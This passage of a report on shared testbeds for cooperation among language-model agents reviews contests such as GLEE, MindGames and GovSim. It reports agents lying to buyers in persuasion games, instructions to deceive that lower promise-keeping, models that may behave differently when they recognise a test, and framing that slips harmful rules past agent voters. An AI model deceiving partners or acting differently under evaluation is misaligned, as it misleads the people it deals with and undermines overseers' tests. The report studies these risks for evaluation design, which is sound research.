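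Vezhnevets and colleagues warned in 2023 that simply asking a language model to play the prisoner's dilemma isn't valid, because the model has read so much about the game. They suggested using a different story with the same incentives. A model that recognised the classic games in Reality Show could have relied on what it had read, so an unfamiliar setting would have made the test better even if it had been less true to life.

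The organisers can also fairly say that they wanted to know how well an agent copes with strangers, not to predict what a society would do. That is a more modest aim, but it still matters who the strangers are. Smith and colleagues expect language-model agents to deal with both people and other AI agents. A character running on Gemma 2 was quite a realistic stand-in for another company's cheap AI agent in 2024, but a much less realistic one for a person, at least if it gave away as much in a long negotiation as it did in the public goods game.

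## What do other shared contests do differently?

In several other environments, agents face opponents that the organisers didn't script. In the GLEE competition of August 2026, agents bargained with other entrants' agents and with people. MindGames, a contest at NeurIPS 2025, matched language-model agents against one another in four games. The 2023 Neural MMO competition put 128 agents at a time into one large game world. Cooperate to Compete, from 2026, is a research environment without prizes, in which people and AI agents played from the same starting positions.

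| | Opponents | What counts | What is the same for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLEE | Entrants' and organisers' agents, people | One's own pay-off, compared with others in the same role | Rules and pay-offs |
| MindGames | Other entrants' agents | Winning | Rules, and frozen agents in the final |
| Cooperate to Compete | Agents run on six language models | Winning | Starting positions |
| Neural MMO | Copies of oneself, then rival entries | Tasks completed | Limit on training, hidden maps and tasks |

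Contests about mixed motives are still uncommon. The 2026 *Competitions* list from AAMAS, a leading conference on multi-agent systems, includes robot routing, team capture the flag and a war game about planets, but no contest that centres on bargaining or on cooperation between parties with conflicting interests.

### Bargaining with a live crowd

*GLEE* (2024) introduced the Games in Language-based Economic Environments (GLEE) software and reported more than 80,000 games among 13 language models. For the contest, the organisers ran the software as a live service from 1 to 29 August and offered $6,000 in prizes. Entrants could connect an agent or play themselves through a website, according to ACL's call for participation, *GLEE Competition*.

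Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, describe the three games, all for two players with 120 seconds per turn:

- In bargaining, the players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, which loses value for each of them every round. If a player loses 10% per round, half of a pot of 100 is worth 50 in the first round and 40.5 in the third. Walking away leaves both with nothing.
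- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, and each may not know what the product is worth to the other. Sometimes no price suits both.
- In persuasion, a seller sees whether each of 20 products is good or worthless and sends the buyer a message about it. The buyer knows only how common good products are and how earlier purchases turned out.

The organisers compared each pay-off with others from the same role in the same version of the game. This avoids the problem that Concordia's organisers had with merchants' profits and strikers' wages, because a seller competes only with other sellers who had the same costs. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, give the formula for a single game:

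G = 2000 + 8000 × (z − 0.5)

Here, z is the share of comparable pay-offs that the player's result beats, adjusted for the strength of the opponent. A middling result gives a G of 2000, and one that beats 60% of comparable pay-offs gives 2800. After each game, the agent's rating moves a small part of the way towards G. The leaderboard also pulled agents with few games towards the starting rating of 1000. After g games, it showed only g/(g + 30) of the difference between an agent's rating and 1000. An agent with a true rating of 2200 would therefore appear at 1600 after 30 games and at 2080 after 270.

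The results below come from four entrants' own papers, including Arnold's *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) and *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (2026) by the winners, Fu, Qi and colleagues.

| Entry | Bargaining | Negotiation | Persuasion | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 2760 | 2762 | 2262 | 1st |
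| Srivastava and Aqlan (best agent) | 2231 | 1970 | 2093 | 26th of 71 ranked accounts |
| Arnold (peak ratings) | 1996 | 2131 | 1942 | 55th of 198 teams |
| Galat and Rizoiu | 2048 | 2026 | 1974 | 96th, 87th and 111th of 471 to 488 agents |

(The numbers of accounts and teams differ, perhaps because only some entrants qualified for a rank.)

A rating of 2760 means the winner's results beat about 60% of comparable ones on average, which is less dominant than the rating sounds. Many games probably end in a near-even split regardless of who plays.

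### Code wins again

Although GLEE is a contest in language, the winning agent hardly used a language model while playing. Fu and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to study records of past games and rewrite the agent's code, which went through 725 revisions. Early versions of the agent could also consult a language model during a game. In one stretch of 57,179 moves, the model gave 233 usable answers and changed the agent's choice ten times. In the later samples the researchers analysed, this feature was off and the agent's messages came from templates.

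Srivastava and Aqlan's agent also played without a language model, and so did Galat and Rizoiu's. The 2023 Melting Pot winners also relied on rules, but people wrote those by hand. Rules can do well at GLEE because the outcome of each game depends on a few numbers and a decision to accept or refuse. Arnold did use a language model to write messages, and found no significant association between their moral tone and negotiation results. In persuasion, buyers bought after 68% of the sales pitches that appealed to loyalty and 50% of those that appealed to care. The agent chose its appeals according to how it was doing, so this difference doesn't show that the wording caused the sales.

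Smith and colleagues designed Concordia's scenarios to test whether agents could achieve mutual gains, but in GLEE a player's rating depends only on the player's own pay-off. Fu and colleagues say that this made their agent firmer in what it demanded and rejected. In some situations it always opened by asking for 55% of the pot.

Selfish scoring didn't stop agents from reaching deals. Galat and Rizoiu's main agent, Milton, agreed with its opponent in 99% of its bargaining games and took 49% of the pot on average. But a ranking by percentiles can't show whether the whole field became more cooperative. If every pair of players learned to settle a round earlier, they would all lose less to delay, but the typical rating would still be 2000.

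Persuasion gave agents a reason to lie, and the sellers in all four entries lied to some extent. How much a seller can lie before the buyer should stop buying depends on a good product's value to the buyer. Suppose half the products are good, the rest are worthless, and each costs 1. If a good product is worth 3, the average product is worth 1.5, so the buyer should keep buying even from a seller who recommends everything. If a good product is worth only 1.5, the seller can recommend at most half of the worthless ones along with all the good ones. Two-thirds of the recommended products are then good, and the buyer breaks even.

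Galat and Rizoiu tested this in 7,391 games, in which they randomly assigned how often their sellers recommended worthless products. In versions of the first kind, sellers who recommended everything made a sale in 81% of rounds, compared with 61% for honest sellers. In versions of the second kind, their sales rate was about 7 percentage points lower than that of honest sellers. Across the experiment, 78% of buyers bought from sellers who recommended everything in the first round, but buyers grew warier, and by the sixth round these sellers did no better than honest ones. The researchers then had Milton recommend everything in the situations where this had increased sales. They caution that the results don't show that deception is desirable or safe outside the contest.

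### A rating that moves while the agent stands still

In the contests of 2023 and 2024, the organisers froze the agents before the final. GLEE's entrants could change their code throughout. This is closer to how a market works, but it made ratings harder to compare. Galat and Rizoiu found that the same named opponents accepted 45% of their near-equal offers at first and 33% after 18 hours. The bargaining rating of their agent Milton rose to 2431 on 29 August, which put it in fourth place, and fell by nearly 400 points within a day. Milton's play hadn't changed, and the ratings of the team's four other agents moved with it. Galat and Rizoiu conclude that a rating only ranks an agent against the others in the pool at that hour.

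Chance also had a large effect. After many games, each new result moves the rating 0.2% of the way towards G, so the last 350 games account for about half of the rating, however many came before. If results are independent and spread evenly over the percentiles, luck alone gives a rating in one game a standard deviation of about 73 points.

Srivastava and Aqlan entered one agent and three copies of it, and all four finished with the same policy. They played about 349,000 games in total, yet their final bargaining ratings ranged from 1987 to 2231. Places in the middle of the table therefore mean little, though the winner was too far ahead of the typical agent for luck to explain.

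The GLEE Competition ranked each account by its best agent, according to the organisers' leaderboard page. This stopped any one team from filling the board with copies, but it also rewarded teams for entering several copies, because the best of four identical agents usually has a higher rating than the expected rating of any one of them. Srivastava and Aqlan's account was ranked by a copy rated 2098, while their main agent finished at 2056.

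Probably few of the opponents were people. Agents learned what kind of opponent they faced in only about half of their games, but in a 45-hour sample of Srivastava and Aqlan's bargaining games, nearly all the opponents of known type were AI agents. A high rating is therefore mostly evidence of success against other programs.

### Winning when rivals break down

MindGames also used entrants' agents as opponents, but its organisers separated practice from the final. Agents played on an open ladder from July 2025. Teams then submitted frozen versions, which started with new ratings. The prizes totalled $10,000, according to MindGames' *Neurips 2025 Competition (Call for Participation)*. *MINDGAMES* (2026), the report on the results, counts 944 agents from 76 teams.

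The game closest to this subject was a prisoner's dilemma for three players, who could talk before each round and then chose separately whether to cooperate with each of the others. But the scoring removed much of the mixed motive. At the end, whoever had the most points received 1 and everyone else received −1. Three players who cooperated throughout would tie and all receive 1. If one defected in the last round, the other two would receive −1, even though they had earned nearly as many points as they would have in the tie. A player who fears this has a reason to defect first. One team, RLGaming, reported that its trained agents ended up always defecting.

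The other games were Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide troops among battlefields; Codenames, a word game between two teams; and Secret Mafia, in which villagers try to identify killers posing as villagers. In Secret Mafia, half of the final games contained an invalid move, and some of these moves ended the game. The top-ranked small agent made an error in 4 of its 130 games, while an opponent made one in 129. Sixty-one of those games ended because an opponent forfeited. The organisers conclude that this ranking largely reflects which agents survived other agents' mistakes.

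The prisoner's dilemma had no such failures, but only because the software replaced every invalid move with cooperation. This protects the other players from a malfunction, but it also means that an agent could get credit for cooperating when it had made an invalid move.

Entrants could choose and train their own language models, which Concordia's organisers had ruled out. One division limited them to open models with at most 9 billion parameters, while the other had no limit. A team called In2AI won the three-game track in both divisions with the same small model, Qwen3-8B, which it had trained by reinforcement learning. In the unlimited division, it beat agents that used GPT-5 with prompts alone. A contest with one fixed model could not have produced this result, though the ranking alone doesn't show how much the model, training and scaffold each contributed.

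The organisers released a fixed set of opponents so that later agents can be compared with those of 2025. The set includes agents from three teams for the three-game track and from four teams for Secret Mafia. A new agent plays a set schedule against them, including 36 games of the prisoner's dilemma, and only the new agent's rating changes. This has the main advantage of Melting Pot's bots, but with opponents that people built to win. The opponents will become outdated as models improve, and a developer can tune an agent to beat them.

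### People in the same seat

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used people in a way that kept the comparison fairly clean. Its game is based on the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret objective to control two particular regions. Players see only the territories they hold or border. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages, and can also send troops to help an opponent. Nothing enforces their deals, so a player who breaks one risks only the others' reaction.

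The researchers recruited 40 students and staff from their university, who played 82 games, each against three AI agents. They then ran games from the same 82 starting positions with the agent being tested in the person's place, so they could compare how the two did. The "Mixed agents" results in the table are averages over six models from three companies.

| | People | Mixed agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
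|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Accepted without a counter-offer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Agreements per deal | 1.52 | 2.25 | 1.97 |
| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

(The paper's introduction gives the share of people's negotiations that ended in a deal as 73.5%, which conflicts with its results section.)

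People clearly made simpler deals and promised less help, but the evidence that they were less reliable is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The gap between people and the mixed agents in keeping agreements could easily be chance (p = 0.43), and only the gap with Gemini 3.1 Pro is statistically significant. The participants also came from a single university, and people may break promises in a conquest game that they would keep elsewhere.

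In further tests from 162 starting positions, agents that could not negotiate won 12.3% of their games, compared with 22.2% for unmodified agents. Instructions to deceive when necessary raised the win rate to 32.7%, but the share of agreements kept fell from 70.6% to 62.2%. Only one player can win, so no outcome is better for all four, and the win rate does not measure whether an agent makes a group better off.

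O'Neill and colleagues plan to release the code and the records of the AI-only games. They will keep the records of the games with human players private to protect the participants, so other researchers will have to recruit their own players to check the human results or add to them.

### A bigger world, with the gifts switched off

Neural MMO, which resembles an online role-playing game, has the richest world of the four. Its agents forage, fight, learn skills and trade on a shared market. The 2023 contest drew over 200 participants. Their agents received a task at the start of each episode, such as reaching a place or acquiring an item. Choe, Suárez and colleagues (2025) report in *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* that entrants had 1,297 training tasks and the organisers tested agents on a separate set of 63. About a fifth of the test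 tasks were of a kind that appeared in training, but only 2% matched a training task in detail. The final also used 256 new maps.

The organisers limited training to the equivalent of eight hours on one A100, a powerful Nvidia chip, to keep the comparison fair. They first tested each entry in a world where it controlled all 128 agents. They then put the nine best entries in a world together, with 14 agents each and two untrained agents to bring the total to 128. In this final, the two winning teams completed about 25% of their tasks, compared with 6% for the organisers' baseline.

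Scores depended heavily on which other agents were present. The top entry completed 17% of its tasks when surrounded by copies of itself and 25% among its rivals, because strong agents hinder those around them. Melting Pot's universalisation test had shown a more extreme form of this effect. The top five entries ranked in the same order in both rounds, however, and the organisers released the code and trained weights of the leading submissions, so later researchers can test new agents against them.

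The size of the world did little to help the study of cooperation, because each agent earned points only for its own task. Both winning teams disabled the actions for giving away items and gold, and one explained that these don't help in a contest where "teamwork is not considered". The third-placed team rewarded its agents for giving things to others and added a channel for them to share information. It completed half as many tasks as the winners, but its entry differed from theirs in many other ways, so the gifts may not have affected the result.

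## What would a more realistic shared testbed need?

A more realistic testbed would need pay-offs that reflect what people want, partners who behave like people, and relationships and rules that last. It would also need more than one language model, scores that account for everyone affected, and hidden scenarios that the organisers regularly replace. Researchers have tried most of these separately, often on small budgets, but nobody appears to have combined them in a testbed that other groups can share.

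### Preferences from people who disagree

The simplest way to find out how much people value an outcome is to ask them. For a pub scenario, a survey could offer a choice between an evening in a favourite pub with one friend and an evening elsewhere with two, three or four, and record how many friends it takes for each person to switch. The designers should keep the individual answers instead of averaging them. Suppose half the people would give up their favourite pub for one extra friend, and the other half only for three. Giving every character the average of two would leave them less to negotiate about than a mixed group would have.

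*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of the cost. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They also answered surveys, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments, then repeated everything except the interview two weeks later. The researchers paid participants $60 for the first stage, $30 for the second and small bonuses. They recruited 1,300 people for the first stage, so the basic payments came to roughly $110,000, not counting the recruitment firm or staff. At the same rates, asking 100 people twice about a contest's scenarios would cost about $9,000, a little less than either contest's prize pool.

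The second round of questions is worth running. In a long survey of social attitudes, participants repeated their earlier answer only 81% of the time, so some of the apparent disagreement between people comes from individuals answering inconsistently.

Park and colleagues used the interviews to simulate the participants. Each agent is a language model that reads one person's whole transcript and then answers as that person. The agents matched 69% of the participants' survey answers, which is 85% of the rate at which participants gave the same answers when surveyed again. Agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and politics reached 71% of that rate.

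Such agents did less well in the part of the study that most resembles a testbed, which is a reason for caution about using them to supply both a testbed's preferences and its partners. In the economic games, which included a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, agents given interviews didn't make significantly smaller errors than agents given only demographic facts or a short self-description. The agents also exaggerated effects in the study's five experiments. They showed the same four effects as the human participants, but three of these were between three and nine times as large. The reported correlation of 0.98 between simulated and human effects depends heavily on one very large effect, and it falls to about 0.75 across the other four experiments.

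A later test was less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with people who had already answered more than 500 questions about themselves. The researchers gave those answers to a language model and had it imitate each person. Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale. The correlation measures how well the model predicted which people would give higher answers than others.

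| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The two studies seem to conflict partly because they calculate correlations differently. Park and colleagues compare each person's answers across questions. An agent that gave the typical American answer to every question could do well on that measure, because some statements are simply more popular than others. Peng and colleagues compare people on the same question, where the typical answer is no help. A testbed with partners who disagree needs the kind of accuracy that Peng and colleagues measured. (The studies also used different material, since one had interviews and the other questionnaires.)

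Even for averages, simulation replaces only a very small survey. The simulated averages in the later study missed the human ones by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error from asking eight to ten people. A survey of 100 would be much more accurate. Designers could use simulated people to try out survey questions, but they should get the pay-offs from real people. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, which presents the interview study, also cautions that current designs aren't reliable enough to use.

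### Partners checked against people

Researchers can test artificial partners against past experiments. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma that people had already played on large networks. Each round, players made one choice that applied to all their neighbours. For each neighbour who cooperated, a player got 7 by cooperating or 10 by defecting. A player got nothing from a neighbour who defected.

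Some models cooperated much more than others. The researchers chose a version of Llama 4 for further study because it came closest to people on a grid of 625 players. The table gives the average share of rounds in which players cooperated, with the standard deviation between players in brackets.

| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.37 (0.17) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| Uneven network | 0.41 (0.16) | 0.31 (0.15) |
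| Grid, neighbours reshuffled each round | 0.29 (0.21) | 0.24 (0.05) |
| Uneven network, neighbours reshuffled | 0.32 (0.21) | 0.36 (0.09) |

Cooperation among the simulated players fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. But the simulated players were much too alike in three of the four networks, and they responded differently from people to what their neighbours had just done. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the players with programs that chose at random, the fluctuations on the fixed networks looked more human, but the players still didn't respond to one another as people had.

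That mismatch matters more than the averages in a test of cooperation. Take the usual prisoner's dilemma pay-offs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. One partner cooperates 40% of the time whatever happens. Another cooperates 70% of the time after the agent cooperates and 10% after it defects. Both cooperate 40% of the time with an agent that cooperates in half of the rounds. But over a long game, the best behaviour towards them is different:

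| Partner | Agent always cooperates | Agent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates 40% regardless | 1.2 per round | 2.6 per round |
| Responds to the agent | 2.1 per round | 1.4 per round |

Maintainers should check each partner's average behaviour, how much partners vary and how they react, and publish all three results. Where human data already exist, this mostly takes computing time. Someone would first have to run a new situation, such as Concordia's strike, with people.

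### Communities with a past

An agent that joins a real workplace or village finds debts, grudges and rules that predate it. The best-developed testbed for such things is the Governance of the Commons Simulation (GovSim), which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Van Erven later reran the study with newer models.

In GovSim's main scenario, five language-model agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, learn what everyone caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100. If the group catches 50 tons, the lake recovers completely. If it catches 60, the remaining 40 become 80, and another catch of 60 leaves 20, which become only 40. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months.

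GPT-4o, the best of the 15 models from 2024 and earlier, kept the resource from running out for the full year in 53% of its runs. Many smaller models used it up in the first month. Conversation reduced overuse by 21%, and asking agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did also helped.

In another test by Piatti and colleagues, four agents had three months to establish good habits before a fifth arrived, who cared only about its own profit and knew nothing of what had happened. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs the four residents persuaded the newcomer to catch less, which is the kind of social skill that the two contests were meant to find.

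Others have since added institutions. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), candidates propose fishing policies and the other agents vote for one each cycle. Only the winner sees the true catches. It reports them to the group and can lie, though rivals may expose it at the next election. Agents remember past votes, catches and conversations. Elected leadership raised the group's welfare by 55% and its survival time by 129%. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) drops GovSim's assumption that all agents have equal rights and lets one agent seize whatever remains in the pool.

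Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, went further by letting agents write their own laws as short computer programs. Software tests each proposed law on a copy of the community before the agents vote, and laws that pass stay in force. They can limit catches, move money, or fine or exile agents. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round. If it falls short, it must live off its savings, and it drops out permanently when they run out.

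When fish were plentiful, communities with laws got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 30 of 40 runs (75%), compared with 21 of 40 (52.5%) without laws. The difference is promising but not established, because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.21). When the lake could feed only four of the five agents, laws made almost no difference.

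These experiments show that lasting rules and memories are practical to include. Rehm's paper, for example, has a single author and a main design of 360 games. Diverging histories still make entries harder to compare, but a testbed could reduce this problem considerably by saving communities after a year or two, including their memories, reputations and laws, and placing every entry in the same saved communities. Concordia's second version already lets users save a simulation. The communities would still develop differently with each entry, but no entry would start with an easier history than another.

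### More than one model

Language models differ far more in how willing they are to cooperate than in how well they coordinate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The standard deviation between models was 6% of the average for coordination, but cooperation differed 48-fold.

Rehm's results support the same conclusion. When fish were plentiful, laws improved survival for five of the eight models and reduced it for one, Mistral Small 4. Each model had only five runs per condition, so some of these differences could be chance, but a study of Mistral Small 4 alone would have given the impression that laws reduce survival.

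*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses one model per GovSim team because a gap in ability could itself lead some agents to dominate, defer to or exploit others. A testbed could therefore run every entry on three models separately, with the same model playing every agent, before adding some runs that mix models. It should report all these results side by side. Using three models instead of one would roughly triple the computing required.

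### Scores that count everyone

Trivedi and colleagues mention two alternatives to measuring welfare as the sum of everyone's rewards. Rawlsian welfare is the reward of whoever does worst. Nash welfare multiplies everyone's gains together, so it falls sharply if anyone gains almost nothing. In this invented example, each entry supplies two agents that meet two outsiders, and the lowest possible reward is 0.

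| Entry | Own agents | Outsiders | Focal average | Total | Worst off | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9 | 1, 1 | 9 | 20 | 1 | 81 |
| B | 6, 6 | 4, 4 | 6 | 20 | 4 | 576 |
| C | 7, 7 | 7, 1 | 7 | 22 | 1 | 343 |

A scores highest on focal return, C on total welfare, and B on the other two. No calculation can settle which result is best, because the measures reflect different views about how much inequality matters. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gives a real example from Chicken, where mutual cooperation and one player backing down often have the same total welfare, but mutual cooperation scores higher on the Rawlsian and Nash measures.

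Publishing several measures takes almost no extra work, since the software has to record the rewards anyway. GovSim reports survival, total gain, efficiency, equality and overuse because Piatti and colleagues thought no single number could describe such a game. Equality alone would have been especially misleading. Groups run on Claude 3 Haiku scored 91.0 for equality and groups run on Claude 3 Opus scored 91.4, although the Haiku groups ruined their resource in a month and the Opus groups lasted nearly seven months on average. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for learning agents, ranks algorithms separately under three types of reward in each environment, so researchers can see whether an algorithm's advantage holds when the reward changes.

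Even a sensible main score can combine very different outcomes. Rehm's counts a run as a success if no remaining member starves, even if the community exiled others. In the harshest setting, communities succeeded in 27.5% of runs when the agents could reason at length, and in the same share when the community began with a full treasury. All 11 successes with reasoning involved exiling members, while 10 of the 11 with a treasury kept all five members.

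A contest still has to name a winner. Organisers could first disqualify any entry that leaves outsiders worse off, on average, than a fixed baseline agent does in the same scenarios, then rank the rest by focal return. An agent could still defend itself against an attacker, because the baseline would face the attacker too, but killing peaceful neighbours would disqualify it.

### Hidden tests that change

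Hidden scenarios become less useful as tests over time because entrants learn from their scores, organisers publish the scenarios for openness, and later language models may be trained on them. Organisers could replace a third of the scenarios every year and publish those they retire. Each scenario would then stay hidden until it was retired, and two-thirds of each year's tests would carry over from the previous year.

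Changing the story is an easy way to make new tests, but it can change their difficulty. GovSim has versions about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river that are mathematically equivalent to its fishing version. Models did better in the fishing version, perhaps because they had to keep track of only one quantity.

Fixed baselines make it easier to compare scores from different years. Suppose a baseline scores 0.50 on last year's scenarios and 0.40 on this year's. An entry that scores 0.52 this year beats the baseline by 0.12, while one that scored 0.58 last year beat it by only 0.08. The comparison is rough, since one baseline may do unusually badly on a particular story, so a testbed should have several. They should run on models whose weights the maintainers can store, because companies withdraw or alter the models they host. Simple programs and calculated ideal strategies are also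 useful, and *Coopetition-Gym v1* includes seven theoretical reference points of this sort.

### How many episodes would it take?

Realistic tests are noisier, so their organisers need to plan how many episodes to run. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, an entry's score varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the organisers want to detect a true difference of 0.02 between two entries. If each entry gets its own random partners and settings, the number of episodes it needs is

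n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.0625 / 0.0004, or 2,450 episodes per entry.

The organisers can run far fewer episodes if they give both entries the same partners, memories, settings and random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Each episode of one entry is then paired with an episode of the other, and an unlucky draw hurts both. If the paired scores have a correlation of ρ, the number of episodes needed per entry falls to (1 − ρ) times what it was. With a correlation of 0.8, 490 pairs are enough.

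The table shows what this would mean for 25 entries, if an episode costs 10 cents to run.

| Design | Episodes per entry | Total episodes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random draws | 2,450 | 61,250 | $6,125 |
| Paired, correlation 0.8 | 490 | 12,250 | $1,225 |
| Paired, correlation 0.8, on three models | 1,470 | 36,750 | $3,675 |
| Paired, correlation 0.3 | 1,715 | 42,875 | about $4,290 |

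Conversations may well have the lower correlation, because the same partner replies differently to different entries. A pilot with a few dozen pairs would show how much pairing helps before the organisers commit to a budget.

More episodes don't make up for too few scenarios. Suppose entry A is better than entry B by 0.02 on average, but its lead varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.1. Even with unlimited episodes, the organisers would need 7.84 × (0.1/0.02)², or 196 scenarios, to have the same chance of showing that A is better in situations of this kind generally. With the 14 hidden scenarios of the Concordia contest, they could expect to detect only leads of about 0.075 or more. Writing scenarios would therefore probably cost much more than running them.

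### Who would look after it?

The Cooperative AI Foundation has already funded part of the groundwork through a $347,424 grant, running from 2024 to 2026, to Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman at the University of Michigan. According to the foundation, the project aims to make evaluations of cooperativeness faster, more rigorous and more standardized, for both reward-trained and language-model agents, in settings that may include people. The evaluation is based on outcomes, so an agent gets credit for how competently and creatively it promotes others' welfare as well as for caring about it. This would help distinguish a well-meaning but ineffective agent from a capable one.

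The foundation's list of grants, last updated in December 2024, shows no outputs from the project, and none appear to have come out since. The researchers may need more time, but anyone building a new testbed can't yet rely on a standard measure from Michigan. The foundation also gave Max Kleiman-Weiner, one of GovSim's creators, $293,574 to study how cooperative norms emerge among self-interested agents and to develop environments such as GovSim.

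Money for new research seems easier to find than money for upkeep. The foundation's page on *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* lists definitions and measures as a high priority for funding. Granted AI, a directory of grants, lists the same subject among the priorities of the foundation's $10 million 2026 call, now closed. But a testbed also needs somebody to fix bugs, replace scenarios, store old models and answer users' questions, and none of this work makes for a good paper. Melting Pot's recent code changes came almost entirely from automated tools.

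A university group with a long grant might be the best host for the testbed. Google DeepMind could keep developing Concordia, while a separate group held the hidden scenarios and ran the official tests. A grant the size of the Michigan one would probably cover one engineer and the computing for two or three years.

Researchers would also need a reason to use a shared testbed instead of building their own. GovSim spread quickly because its code was public and its idea easy to grasp, but its successors changed the rules. In Faulkner and colleagues' version, the stock multiplies by a random number between 1 and 3 instead of doubling, and Rehm's agents can starve, so survival rates can't be compared across versions. Maintainers could ask anyone who extends the testbed to also run an unchanged core small enough to finish overnight on one machine. The best attraction may be data on human behaviour,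 because few groups can afford to survey hundreds of people or run them through a strike, and most would rather use a ready-made comparison than collect their own.

Emanuel Tewolde's work suggests there is demand for such a testbed. Tewolde entered the Concordia contest and later worked on *CoopEval*. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde describes a longer programme of comparing the mechanisms that help agents cooperate. That programme would benefit from a maintained set of partners and scenarios.

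### Would realism invite false confidence?

People may trust a simulated village with surveyed preferences, elections and old grudges more than they should, because it looks less like a game than a grid of coloured squares does. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) questions whether stylised mixed-motive games can predict what agents do once companies deploy them, because behaviour depends so much on context. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* describes validation against the real world as a major open question. Adding detail resolves neither concern and can make errors harder to see. The Llama 4 players would have looked convincingly human to anyone who checked only their average cooperation over time.

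Small changes in wording can also matter more than the detail. In one of Rehm's experiments, one sentence of framing could raise the share of agents that voted for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. A researcher who had tried only one wording could have concluded that the agents were selfish or selfless, depending on the wording.

This is a strong reason to test a realistic simulation, but it hardly favors unrealistic ones, which have the same gap between test and real life. Maintainers could publish a prediction of how people will behave in a scenario that nobody has run, then run that scenario with people. Paying 200 participants $10 each would cost $2,000. If the predictions held for bargaining but failed for strikes, users would know which results to trust.

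The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* also warns that language models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The foundation thinks this risk is greatest in simulations that look very unlike the places where agents currently work. The most useful realistic scenarios may therefore be mundane. Booking shared laboratory equipment, for example, is closer to what agents do now than playing a village elder who fears raiders. The foundation also suggests separately measuring the abilities and tendencies that make up cooperation. Such tests are easier to interpret, though an agent that understands others and keeps promises in separate tests might still do badly when two promises conflict.

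### Better social skills, better manipulation

An agent that can persuade a greedy newcomer to fish less can perhaps also persuade a careful one to fish more. Smith and colleagues found that persuasion was the main ability separating the top Concordia entries from the baseline, but their contest did not separately test whether agents used it honestly. A testbed whose partners react like people would be more useful for studying persuasion, but also for training an agent to deceive people.

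Rehm's voting experiment shows how closely the two uses are linked. Rehm varied only when a law would exile a member. The law received 8% of votes when the preview named the victim at once, and 55% when the exile waited for a future crisis, so that the preview showed no effects. Showing voters the law's full code didn't close the gap, even though most of them described the removal in their own words. People who design voting rules for AI agents can use this result to make harm more visible, but others can use it to get a harmful rule past the agents.

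The Cooperative AI Foundation asks applicants for rigorous arguments about whether particular cooperative abilities are desirable. It also scheduled a seminar for November 2026 on how well AI agents can persuade, deceive and coerce one another. Chandler Smith, the first author of the Concordia contest's report, was one of the speakers.

A testbed could at least score honest and deceptive persuasion separately, using some scenarios where the truth would persuade and others where only a lie would. Software could compare what an agent told its partners with the game master's records, and check whether the partners ended up better off than if they had ignored the agent. A persuasive agent that scored well only in the scenarios where the truth would persuade would be a better candidate for deployment than one that scored well in both kinds.

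However, scoring doesn't stop anyone from training on the lies. Maintainers could keep the partners based on human data on their own server, limit how often each team can use them, and release only summary results. Park and colleagues similarly protect their participants' privacy by giving anyone aggregate answers to fixed tasks but requiring researchers to get approval to question individual agents. Their participants also have 25 years to withdraw their data, so a testbed with such partners would have to record whose data was in each year's set and rerun its baselines when somebody withdrew.
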